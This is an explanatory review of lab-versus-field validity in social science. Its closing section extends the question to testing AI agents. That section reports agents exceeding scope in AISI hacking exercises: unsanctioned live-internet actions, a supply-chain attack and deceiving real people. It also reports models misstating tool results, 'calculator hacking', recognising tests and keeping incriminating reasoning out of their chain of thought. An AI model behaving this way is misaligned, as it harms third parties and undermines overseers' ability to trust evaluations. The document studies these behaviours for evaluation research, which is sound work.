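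Limited attention explains why an effect is larger in the survey. To explain reversals, Fu and Li add that the weight people give an attribute can depend on which others are listed, so adding one can change which candidate looks better. They predicted that effects would shrink or even reverse as a survey listed more attributes, and found support for this in existing data and in new preregistered experiments. These tests compare shorter with longer surveys, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how much of the gap in the corruption study it explains. In a 2014 study, a survey experiment matched real behaviour well, which Fu and Li attribute partly to the survey including nearly everything people would have considered in the real decision.

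### Predicting what the same person will do

All the comparisons so far concern effects. A separate question is whether a person who acts generously in a laboratory also acts generously outside it. Answering it requires a correlation across people, with one laboratory score and one field score for each person, rather than the lab-field correlation, which is calculated across effects.

An effect can be the same size in the lab and the field even when people's behaviour in one setting is unrelated to their behaviour in the other. In the invented example below, four people can give away money in each setting, either alone or while someone watches.

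| Person | Laboratory, alone | Laboratory, watched | Field, alone | Field, watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £1 | £1 | £2 |
| 2 | £1 | £2 | £3 | £4 |
| 3 | £2 | £3 | £0 | £1 |
| 4 | £3 | £4 | £2 | £3 |

Being watched raises giving by £1 in both settings, so the laboratory effect matches the field effect exactly. But people's giving in the laboratory is uncorrelated with their giving in the field, because whatever makes person 3 generous in the laboratory does not operate in the field. A charity could use this experiment to decide whether collectors should stand where donors can see them, but not to decide whom to ask. If instead the same people were the most generous in both settings but being watched mattered only in the laboratory, the experiment would help the charity decide whom to ask but mislead it about where collectors should stand.

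Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, tested whether economic games predict individual behaviour. In a *social preference game*, people make choices about money that affect others, and researchers treat these choices as measures of traits such as altruism or trust. In the *dictator game*, for example, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say.

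The working-paper version, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015), describes 363 people who came to a London laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day they reported how often they had done things like giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second they played seven games. On the third they did an unrelated task and received £30, always in the same mixture of notes and coins so that everyone had change. As they left, each met one of five situations that the researchers had staged:

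- a man needed help carrying two boxes to the basement (88% helped)
- a man with a dead battery asked to borrow a phone (70% lent one)
- a collector asked for money for a children's charity (58% gave)
- a collector asked for money for an environmental charity (33% gave)
- a collector asked for money for the laboratory's own research (50% gave).

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez correlated eight decisions from the games with behaviour in the five situations and with a sixth measure that combined the three requests for money. Only one of the 48 correlations was significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. The games predicted people's own reports of past helpfulness only slightly better, with no correlation above .2.

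The field samples were small, with between 44 and 73 people in each situation, and some of the game decisions were made by only half of them. With 50 people, a true correlation of .2 would reach significance only about a quarter of the time, so the study could easily miss any one weak relation. But if all 48 relations were that strong, roughly ten or more should have been significant. Most of the game decisions correlated with one another, so the games were not simply measuring noise, but people's fairly consistent behavior across games did not extend to the field situations.

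Earlier studies had reported mixed results, usually for one game and one field behaviour. The 2019 article combined them in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between people's behaviour in the game and in the field was .14, and 39.7% of the correlations were significant. The average may be too high if researchers are more likely to publish studies that find a correlation.

### Making the game resemble the field

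Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, asked whether a more realistic game would predict better. They recruited 440 people and asked most of them to play one or two of four versions of the dictator game, each more like a street collection than the last. A few days later, the participants received €15 and walked through a university square, where a woman with a bucket asked them to donate to a charity. Some weeks after that, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded how far each person explored the links. The table gives the correlations across people between each game and the two field behaviours. (The donation figures for Games 2 and 3 are worked out from the reported changes between games.)

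| Game | What it adds | Correlation with donations | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard game: €5 from the experimenter, to share with another participant | .21 | .16 |
| 2 | A charity as the recipient | .18 | .14 |
| 3 | Participants earn the money by typing | .58 | −.04 |
| 4 | A collector with a bucket asks in person | .65 | .03 |

A correlation of .65 is very high for two single acts. Most of the increase came when participants had to earn the money, and the rise from Game 3 to Game 4 could be due to chance. Wang and Navarro-Martinez always added the features in the same order, so earning the money may matter this much only when the recipient is a charity.

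Game 4 predicts donations well because it is almost the same task, down to the collector's question, but it has almost no relation to interest in volunteering. Some participants may also have wanted to act consistently with what they had done a few days earlier. Control groups who had not played the games donated similar amounts, which shows that playing did not change the overall pattern of donations, but individuals may still have repeated their earlier choices.

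Even in the field, donating in the square and showing interest in volunteering were almost unrelated (r = .02 across 366 people). The standard game therefore failed partly because it is hard to predict any single act from another, whether the first happens in the lab or in the field. Wang and Navarro-Martinez note that abstract games correlate fairly well with measures that combine many behaviours, which suggests that the games capture a broad tendency too weak to show up clearly in one encounter.

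### Levitt and List against Camerer

Economists have argued about these questions since 2007, when Steven Levitt and John List challenged the use of laboratory games to measure behaviour outside the laboratory. Participants know that a researcher is watching, play for small stakes, choose from a restricted set of actions and are often unlike the people who make the real decisions. Levitt and List's best argument is that economic theory predicts people will behave differently under these conditions. If being watched makes people more generous, laboratory studies will all overstate generosity, even if they are careful and agree with one another.

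Colin Camerer replied that laboratory experiments have no fixed set of faults, because an experimenter can raise the stakes, recruit different people or allow more choices. He argued that a mismatch with the field is evidence against the laboratory only if the two studies were otherwise alike. In six close comparisons, he found general agreement and no replicated case of a laboratory result failing in the field. His review is weaker, as Coppock and Green observe, because he used a different standard for each comparison. He looked for effects with the same sign in one, effects of similar size in another and a modest correlation in a third.

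Most of the evidence on treatment effects supports Camerer, including the 12 deliberate pairs and the studies of peer effects. The success of Game 4 also supports his view that better design can repair a poor match. The evidence on individuals and on how generous people are supports Levitt and List. In Game 2, 15% of participants gave nothing to charity, whereas about half gave nothing in the square, and those who gave nothing there had given an average of €1.96 out of €5 in the laboratory. The survey experiment on corruption also supports Levitt and List, although it concerns a treatment effect.

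The choice of studies may also have biased the comparison. Researchers ran most of the field experiments in Coppock and Green's review to confirm or challenge an existing laboratory result. Coppock and Green recommend starting in the field instead, with questions such as whether threats or moral appeals make people pay their taxes, and then testing whether a laboratory experiment would have given the same answer.

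## Doubts about the effect sizes being compared

The comparisons so far mostly treat published effect sizes as accurate. If the laboratory averages are too large, an effect can look smaller in the field even when it is the same size in both settings. Critics have also asked whether laboratory and field results differ any more than results from two laboratories do, and whether laboratory results should match field results.

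### Inflated averages

Researchers and journals publish significant or striking results more often than others, a tendency called *publication bias*. It inflates average effect sizes most when studies are small. Suppose that the true effect is d = 0.20 and that each study compares two groups of 50 people. Random error spreads the results around the true effect with a standard deviation of about 0.20, and a result must reach roughly 0.39 to be statistically significant. If journals print only the significant results, the published average is about 0.50, two and a half times the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group, nearly every result is significant and the published average stays close to 0.20.

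Meta-analysis cannot average out this error, because the published studies all err in the same direction. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2019) estimated how large the error might be by checking 15 meta-analyses in psychology against large replications of the same effects. In each replication, many laboratories ran the same experiment following a preregistered plan, and all their results were included. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the 15 effects, and the meta-analytic estimates were almost three times as large on average.

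A factor of three is probably too high for psychology as a whole, since researchers may prefer to replicate findings they already doubt. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses*, used statistical corrections instead of new experiments and estimated that 605 psychology meta-analyses overstated their effects by a factor of about 1.39. But this estimate assumes that each effect exists. The same corrections lowered the median probability that an effect exists from 98.9% to 55.7%, so 1.39 may be too low.

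Dividing every laboratory effect by the same number does not change the lab-field correlation, but it can reverse a conclusion about effect size. The table applies both factors to three pairs from the 1999 comparison, on the assumption that only the laboratory effects are inflated.

| Relation | Laboratory d, as published | Divided by 1.39 | Divided by 3 | Field d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity and aggression | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
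| Difficulty of a goal and performance | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Social loafing | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

All three published effects are weaker in the field. With the smaller correction, the first two are about equal in both settings. With the larger correction, all three are stronger in the field, so there is no weaker effect of goals in real jobs to explain.

Field studies are also published in journals, so their effects are probably inflated too. If laboratory and field effects are inflated by the same factor, the ratio between them is still correct. Nobody has measured whether the factors differ in these collections. The workplace effects that Vanhove and Harms compared averaged .25 in the laboratory and .14 in the field. If only the laboratory effects were inflated, a factor of 1.8 would explain the whole gap, and that is well within the range of the two estimates of inflation.

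Inflation may also vary with the size of the effect. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the same 15 effects and found that the two sets of estimates correlated at r = .72. The line that best fits them is

replication d = 0.80 × meta-analytic d − 0.18

On this line, a published average of 1.0 corresponds to a replication effect of 0.62, an average of 0.6 to 0.30, and an average of 0.3 to 0.06. The line is imprecise because it is based on only fifteen points. But if it is roughly right, large published effects are somewhat exaggerated, while the true effects behind small ones may be close to zero and could easily have the opposite sign.

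### Does publication bias explain the whole gap?

Lewis and colleagues doubted that publication bias could explain all of what Kvarven and colleagues found. To test this, they made a deliberately pessimistic estimate by discarding every significant result in the expected direction and averaging only the results that were nonsignificant or in the opposite direction. If journals select only for significance, the remaining studies are a fair sample of all such results, and their average is the lowest effect size that publication bias could justify.

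They could do this worst-case calculation for 13 of the 15 effects. The average estimate fell from d = 0.39 to 0.17, yet in 62% of cases the adjusted estimate was still larger than the replication effect. If journals select only for significance, something else must have contributed to the gap. But researchers may also prefer to publish non-significant results that point in the expected direction, or adjust their analyses until an effect looks bigger. In that case, the true worst case is worse than the calculated one.

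Part of the gap could come from the replications themselves. One of the 15 effects is that people become more willing to meet members of another group after imagining a pleasant encounter with one. In the original experiment, non-Muslim British students imagined meeting a British Muslim. Later researchers usually chose a group that suited their own country, but 34 of the 35 laboratories in the replication used Muslims, even though attitudes to Muslims probably differ across the nine countries involved. A standard procedure prevents selective reporting, but it may also weaken an effect that depends on local circumstances. If so, the true effect size may lie between the two estimates.

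Publication bias can also make it look as if effects fail to carry over from research to practice. A *nudge* is an attempt to influence a decision without banning anything or changing the financial incentives much, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", government teams that test nudges in public services. The share of people who did what the nudge encouraged rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the government trials.

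In DellaVigna and Linos's model, selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap between published nudge trials and government ones, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. The published trials would have looked more successful even if the two groups had been identical. Most of the remaining difference came from the nudges themselves, so the gap does not show that a nudge loses five-sixths of its effect when a government adopts it.

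The details are in a working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020). The median group that received a nudge had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones, so a typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. The nudge units kept a record of every trial, whereas an academic trial with no significant result had an estimated 10% chance of publication. Correcting for this selective publication lowered the academic average to 3.2 points.

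The 70% figure is uncertain. The working paper had concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap. It also found that the features of the trials and nudges could explain two-thirds of the gap if the analysis ignored sample size. These explanations overlap because academics more often nudge people in person, which may work better than a letter but is hard to do with 10,000 people.

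### How well do two laboratories agree?

When an effect halves in the field, the drop is evidence about the field only if the effect would not also have halved in another laboratory. Lewis and Frank, two of the researchers behind the reanalysis of the 15 effects, had repeated a laboratory experiment on how social context affects the learning of categories. They found an effect of d = 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. Over four further attempts they removed small differences in method, and the effect in the last one was 0.71, although the theory gave no reason to expect these differences to matter.

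Laboratories get much more similar results when they follow the same procedure. *Heterogeneity in Direct Replications in Psychology and Its Association With Effect Size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) examined 68 effects from multi-laboratory projects. For 48 of them, chance could explain the variation between laboratories. The projects had on average only a 43% chance of detecting small real differences, so they could have missed some. Still, ordinary changes of laboratory and participants seem to matter less than changes of procedure. Moving a study to the field nearly always changes the procedure too, so independent teams that each design their own version of a study are a fairer baseline than laboratories that share a procedure.

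The largest recent source for such a baseline is a *Nature* article by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The replication teams started with the original methods but could adapt them to make a better test. The median effect fell from r = .25 in the original studies to .10 in the replications. The rank-order correlation between the original and replication effects was .43.

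Both figures look worse than Vanhove and Harms's for workplace effects, which shrank less between laboratory and field and had a rank-order correlation of .61. But Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, which tend to be inflated by chance, and compared single studies instead of averages. They also recorded every original effect as positive, which can by itself lower a correlation, as it did for the 1999 pairs. The comparison is therefore not evidence that effects hold up better in the field than in replications, though Tyner and colleagues' figures do show that a single published laboratory effect may shrink by half or more when the study is repeated, even without a change of setting.

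The baseline for direction is harder to establish. Of the 274 claims, 24 (8.8%) produced a significant result in the opposite direction. This isn't directly comparable to the 14% of pairs that reversed in Mitchell's study, because Mitchell counted every change of sign, significant or not. Another 98 of the 274 claims produced no significant result when replicated. If 15 of those results were reversed, the total would be 14%. If all 98 were noise, about half would be reversed and the total would be 27%.

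*A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* (van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek, 2026) estimates how often a study's observed effect has the same sign as the true one. It uses a statistical model of about 180,000 studies in 16 collections, based on each study's *z-value*, its effect divided by the standard error. Among significant results, the estimate is between 96% and 100% in every collection. An exact repetition of those studies would be significant in the same direction only 58% to 78% of the time. Many findings that "fail to replicate" therefore probably have the right direction, and the second study failed to confirm it because of its small size or chance.

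Mitchell did not require effects to be significant, and results in general are less reliable than significant ones. In van Zwet and colleagues' collection of psychology meta-analyses, 72% of all results have the correct sign. Two such studies of the same true effect could therefore disagree about its direction up to 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28).

Averages should reverse sign much less often than single studies. Suppose the true effect is r = .10 in both settings. A single study of 100 people has about a 16% chance of producing an estimate with the wrong sign, but the average of ten such studies has less than a 0.1% chance. Mitchell's 14% concerns averages, so it is more worrying than the same percentage would be for single studies. Chance may still explain some of his reversals where an average comes from only a few samples.

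Neither baseline is directly comparable with the 14%. Tyner and colleagues compared single studies from several disciplines, more than half of them using existing data instead of new experiments, and van Zwet and colleagues modelled exact repetitions that nobody carried out. A fair baseline would come from the meta-analyses that Mitchell used. One could randomly divide the laboratory studies of each topic into two sets, making one as small as the field set, and count how often the two averages have opposite signs. If they did for 10% of topics, most of the 14% would be ordinary disagreement between studies, whereas a rate of 2% would mean that the setting, or something that changes with it, explained most of the reversals.

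The closest comparison is Mitchell's correlation of .57 between two types of field study, but it reflects how the effects rank more than whether they go in the same direction.

### Whether agreement is the right test

Some psychologists think comparing laboratory and field effects misses the purpose of an experiment. Mook gave four uses for artificial experiments: showing that an effect can happen at all, showing that it survives conditions that ought to prevent it, testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, and creating conditions with no counterpart in everyday life to learn how a process works. None of these uses requires the result to describe life outside the laboratory.

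Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience showed that a person in authority could get ordinary people to give a stranger electric shocks, though hardly anyone is ever told to do this. A field study that found less obedience in offices would not make that result false, because the result is about what can happen. Similarly, it doesn't matter that nobody normally studies inside a box of flashing lights, because the experimenters used the box to learn how memory works.

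*External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) similarly argues that researchers do not run experiments on aggression to estimate how common or strong something is in a population, so an experiment does not fail if it gets that number wrong. But the article also treats whether a laboratory result holds elsewhere as an empirical question, as Anderson and Bushman do.

In 2020 the psychologist Roy Baumeister went further, arguing that a laboratory experiment is a good way to find out whether one thing causes another but is mostly useless for predicting how large the effect will be in ordinary life. Laboratory effects can be too large because the experimenter has removed everything that would compete with the cause. They can also be too small because ethics and practical limits allow only a weak version of the cause. For example, being insulted by a rude experimenter is milder than being humiliated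 in front of one's colleagues. Since the two errors go in opposite directions, no single correction can turn a laboratory effect into a field effect.

Baumeister's reasons are good, and they fit the pairs that changed most. But laboratory effects do carry some information about size, because they still correlate with field effects (.56 in the 1999 data) when all the laboratory effects are given the same sign. A large laboratory effect is therefore some reason to expect a larger than usual field effect, although it's a poor guide to the exact number.

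Mook's defence also has a limit. Like Inbar, *On effects that do occur* (2023) distinguishes effects that can be made to occur from effects that do occur. Its main example is a 2009 study by Song and Schwarz, in which people rated invented food additives as more harmful when the names were hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka later found the same result with the original ten names, but not with 50 new names produced by a standard procedure. The effect may depend on those original names, and nobody knows how often shoppers come across names like them. Publication bias is not the problem here, because the original result was repeatable.

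Even the narrow result is useful for a theory of how people judge risk, as a first sign that ease of reading can matter. But it would be a poor basis for advising a manufacturer to rename its ingredients. The manufacturer needs to know whether the effect occurs in shops, whether it persists when people can see the price and the brand, and whether it is big enough to justify new labels. Mook's argument does not help with these questions because it gives up the claim that the result describes life outside the laboratory, and the advice depends on that claim.

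Drug researchers routinely screen thousands of molecules that do something promising under special conditions, and *On effects that do occur* reports that more than 99% prove useless in later tests. Psychologists more often stop before those later tests. In 2020, Campbell and Brauer searched for randomized experiments in which a way of reducing prejudice had worked at least a month later, on an outcome with real consequences such as grades or staff turnover. They found barely a handful, and even in those the effect usually appeared on only one of many outcomes.

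## AI agents tested in sandboxes and in open use

People who test AI agents would benefit from a study like Mitchell's, measuring many behaviours both in a sandbox and in open deployment. No such study seems to exist, although a limited search could have missed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, warns that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. It mentions error-prone models that scored about as well as more reliable ones.

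Most measurements of AI systems are also levels rather than effects. Like the amount people give away in a dictator game, the share of tasks on which an agent breaks a rule can be larger or smaller in real use, but it can't change sign. A result can reverse only if it compares two rates, such as how often a new model and an old one break rules.

### Predicting misbehaviour from old conversations

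The nearest thing to a lab-field correlation comes from OpenAI and mostly concerns chat. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

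Across three releases, the 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates correlated at r = .91. Williams and colleagues calculated this correlation on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. Some results for one model, GPT-5.4, appear below as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
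| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The correlation is slightly higher than the .89 for I-O psychology, and it too is high in large part because the rates vary widely. GPT-5.4's most common misbehaviour was over a hundred times as frequent as its rarest. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation between prediction and outcome is .88, while guessing without a simulation that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's would have given .87 (both figures are recalculated from the published rates). Williams and colleagues also found no overall advantage for the simulation over this guess in a formal test planned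 in advance.

Developers mainly want to know what will change with a new model. The predicted and actual changes from the previous model to GPT-5.4, recalculated in the same way, correlate at only .39. The correlation rises to .73 if we exclude calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched for something.

The simulation was better at predicting direction. Across nine kinds of forbidden content and three releases, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for OpenAI's usual method, which tests models on prompts that earlier models handled badly. The simulation was right in 12 of the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 8 of the 14 with smaller changes. Small changes reverse easily for the same reason that small effects did in Mitchell's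 data. The simulation's one error among the larger changes was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall of about a third and the actual rate rose by two-thirds.

Of the 20 predicted rates for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two of the observed rate. Calculator hacking was predicted to become rarer, but it became more common and occurred 21 times as often as predicted.

Williams and colleagues could also look for the cause of these errors by changing one feature at a time, which none of the teams in Coppock and Green's review had done. First they had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the test environment. Because the model and conversations matched real use, any remaining difference had to come from the environment. Then they substituted conversations with the previous model to measure the effect of changing the conversations. The environment caused most of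 the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main problem was a difference between the test software and the live system, which they have since corrected.

There are reasons to be cautious about the agreement. The grader was itself an OpenAI model, and any misbehaviour it missed would be absent from both the predicted and the actual rates. The team fixed its final GPT-5.4 predictions after the release but before anyone had looked at the outcomes, and it analysed the other releases retrospectively. The method will also usually miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

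Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions of which of two models would do better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### From chat to coding agents

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it acts on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands, and the result of each can depend on files, networks and earlier commands. Testing an unreleased model on the real systems would risk causing the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

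Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. To check the realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

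GPT-5.4 then misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in real use inside the company. The model, tasks and grading were the same in both, so this is good evidence that a careful reconstruction can work. But the imitator could look up what had really happened, which helps less when a new model takes different actions. Predicting a new model's behaviour is a harder test. The team published predictions for GPT-5.5 but not the actual rates to compare them with.

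OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview does not give the corresponding rates from real use.

### The same code judged by two standards

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, compared automated tests with human review of the same fixes. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes to the code.) The fixes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, whose tests check whether an agent's fix works. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written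 each one.

Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, and those in the study accepted only 68% of a set of human fixes that their projects had adopted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by .68, so that a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points lower than the automated scores on average. METR's counts imply that about 56% of the AI fixes passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 21%, or a little over 30% after the adjustment.

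The models, tasks and code were identical, so the gap must come from how the fixes were judged. In Campbell's terms this is a question of construct validity, since a fix can pass the tests without being usable by a project. Some fixes were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not solve the problem.

However, the maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, and the agents could not revise their work after criticism, whereas human programmers usually can. METR therefore doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They might score higher in real use with feedback or better instructions.

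Newer models did better by both standards. Improvement appeared to be 9.6 percentage points a year slower by the maintainers' standard, but the evidence for this difference is weak, and it is no longer significant when the analysis includes only models that led the field on their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may be out of date.

Automated tests can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that a test written for one particular fix may reject other correct ones. METR found this for only one of the 27 problems it checked, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives missing tools and needless refusals as other reasons a score may be too low. Subtracting 24 points from every benchmark score would therefore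 be a mistake.

### A simulated shop and several real ones

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, has tested them in both simulated and real businesses. In the simulated version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Each model's score is its average over five runs.

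In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a real-world counterpart to sandbox tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic later reported that the store had lost money. Employees had talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed the set-up for a second phase. They also put a vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes how people there quickly manipulated the agent. The store in that title, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 as a further test, this time of an AI running a whole business.

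The simulated and real shops share only a general task, so they are not closely matched lab-field pairs. Each real shop gives one result over weeks or months, while the simulation's result is an average over several simulated years. The designers also changed the simulation based on the real shops, so any later agreement between the two would partly result from its design. The same was true of the street-collection game, which closely copied real street collections.

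The customers may be the most important difference. Staff at an AI company and journalists writing about AI have more reason than ordinary shoppers to see what they can get an agent to do, so this may happen less often in other shops than it did in the early ones. A proper comparison would give the same model the same stock, prices and instructions in the sandbox and in open use. It would also need several real shops, because one shop's loss could be bad luck.

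### Attacks inside and outside a simulation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network, but they could use the live internet to download tools. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, some of them aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

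Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the other nine of the 10 runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's. The actions therefore occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of Sol's 35 (3%).

In September AISI reported tests in which the internet was also simulated. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits of the exercise clearer.

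Sol took part in both exercises, and also in an earlier set of AISI cyber tests described in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cyber tests | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action to complete the task | 12.6% |
| Live internet, July | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% (1 of 35) |
| Simulated internet, September | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% |

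The last two rows count different things, so they can't be compared as a laboratory rate and a field rate. Also, even if the runs were independent, one case in 35 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%. The July runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

The tasks and instructions also differed. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. OpenAI notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the September tests, and scenarios where something has already gone wrong should produce more misbehaviour than ordinary ones. The reported September figures also exclude Mythos 5, which took nearly all the July actions.

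Most importantly, neither exercise was open deployment. The July agents could affect real people, but they were still being tested, with their usual filters off and no ordinary user to serve. AISI is not certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

In the earlier cyber tests, Sol tried to cheat more often than Anthropic's Mythos Preview (12.6% against 7.8%), but on the live internet it misbehaved much less often than Mythos 5. These results do not establish a reversal between the two settings, because Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are different models and the two tests used different definitions of misbehaviour.

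The results from two sandboxes conflict more clearly. Astra looked better behaved than Sol in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, with about half as many serious flags, but it completed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol in AISI's simulation. Both results can be true, because OpenAI's simulation covered employees' everyday programming and AISI's covered hacking tasks with the filters off. To predict which model would behave better in open deployment, a reader would first need to know which kind of task it would mostly do there, much as the sex difference in helping depends on the kind of help.

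The July runs are more useful as evidence of what can happen, the first of Mook's uses for an artificial experiment. They show that an agent can try to deceive real people in pursuit of a goal without being instructed to deceive, but not how often this would happen among ordinary users.

Tests of ability also lack field results. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that Astra and a newer version of it broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. But the network had no real users and no security staff to respond to an attack, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

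That warning fits a rule proposed in *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. AISI's evidence about the models' technical skill is strong, but a claim about defended organizations also needs evidence about defenders, and the exercise had none.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Levitt and List worried that people behave differently when they know a researcher is watching. The equivalent for AI is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. AISI calls it the main limitation of the September simulations.

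Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was being tested. They also searched it for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how someone would check or grade the model's work.

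| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Stated awareness of a test (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |

The alignment tests in the last row check for behaviour such as scheming or cheating. The conventional tests were easy to recognize, often because of simple cues such as exam-style questions. The first row shows that models can recognize tests, but not that they usually do, because a copy asked directly whether a transcript is a test may notice things the original model ignored while working. In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which makes the predictions from those conversations more believable.

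Stated awareness probably underestimates how often models recognize tests, since a model need not write down everything that affects its answer. OpenAI's overview reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. A fall in stated awareness in newer models could therefore mean that they recognize fewer tests or only that they mention it less often.

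Awareness matters for transfer only if it changes behaviour. Williams and colleagues had another model judge this from the written reasoning, and the judge model rated awareness as influencing decisions more in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. This is suggestive, but the written reasoning may not reveal the real cause of a decision.

In 2025 Anthropic made a more direct comparison, between runs in which a model said its scenario was real and runs in which it said the scenario was a test. The comparison is correlational because the runs were grouped by what the model said. Both groups were also simulated, so we could not infer the rate in open deployment from even a large difference between them. A better experiment would randomly add or remove cues that reveal a test.

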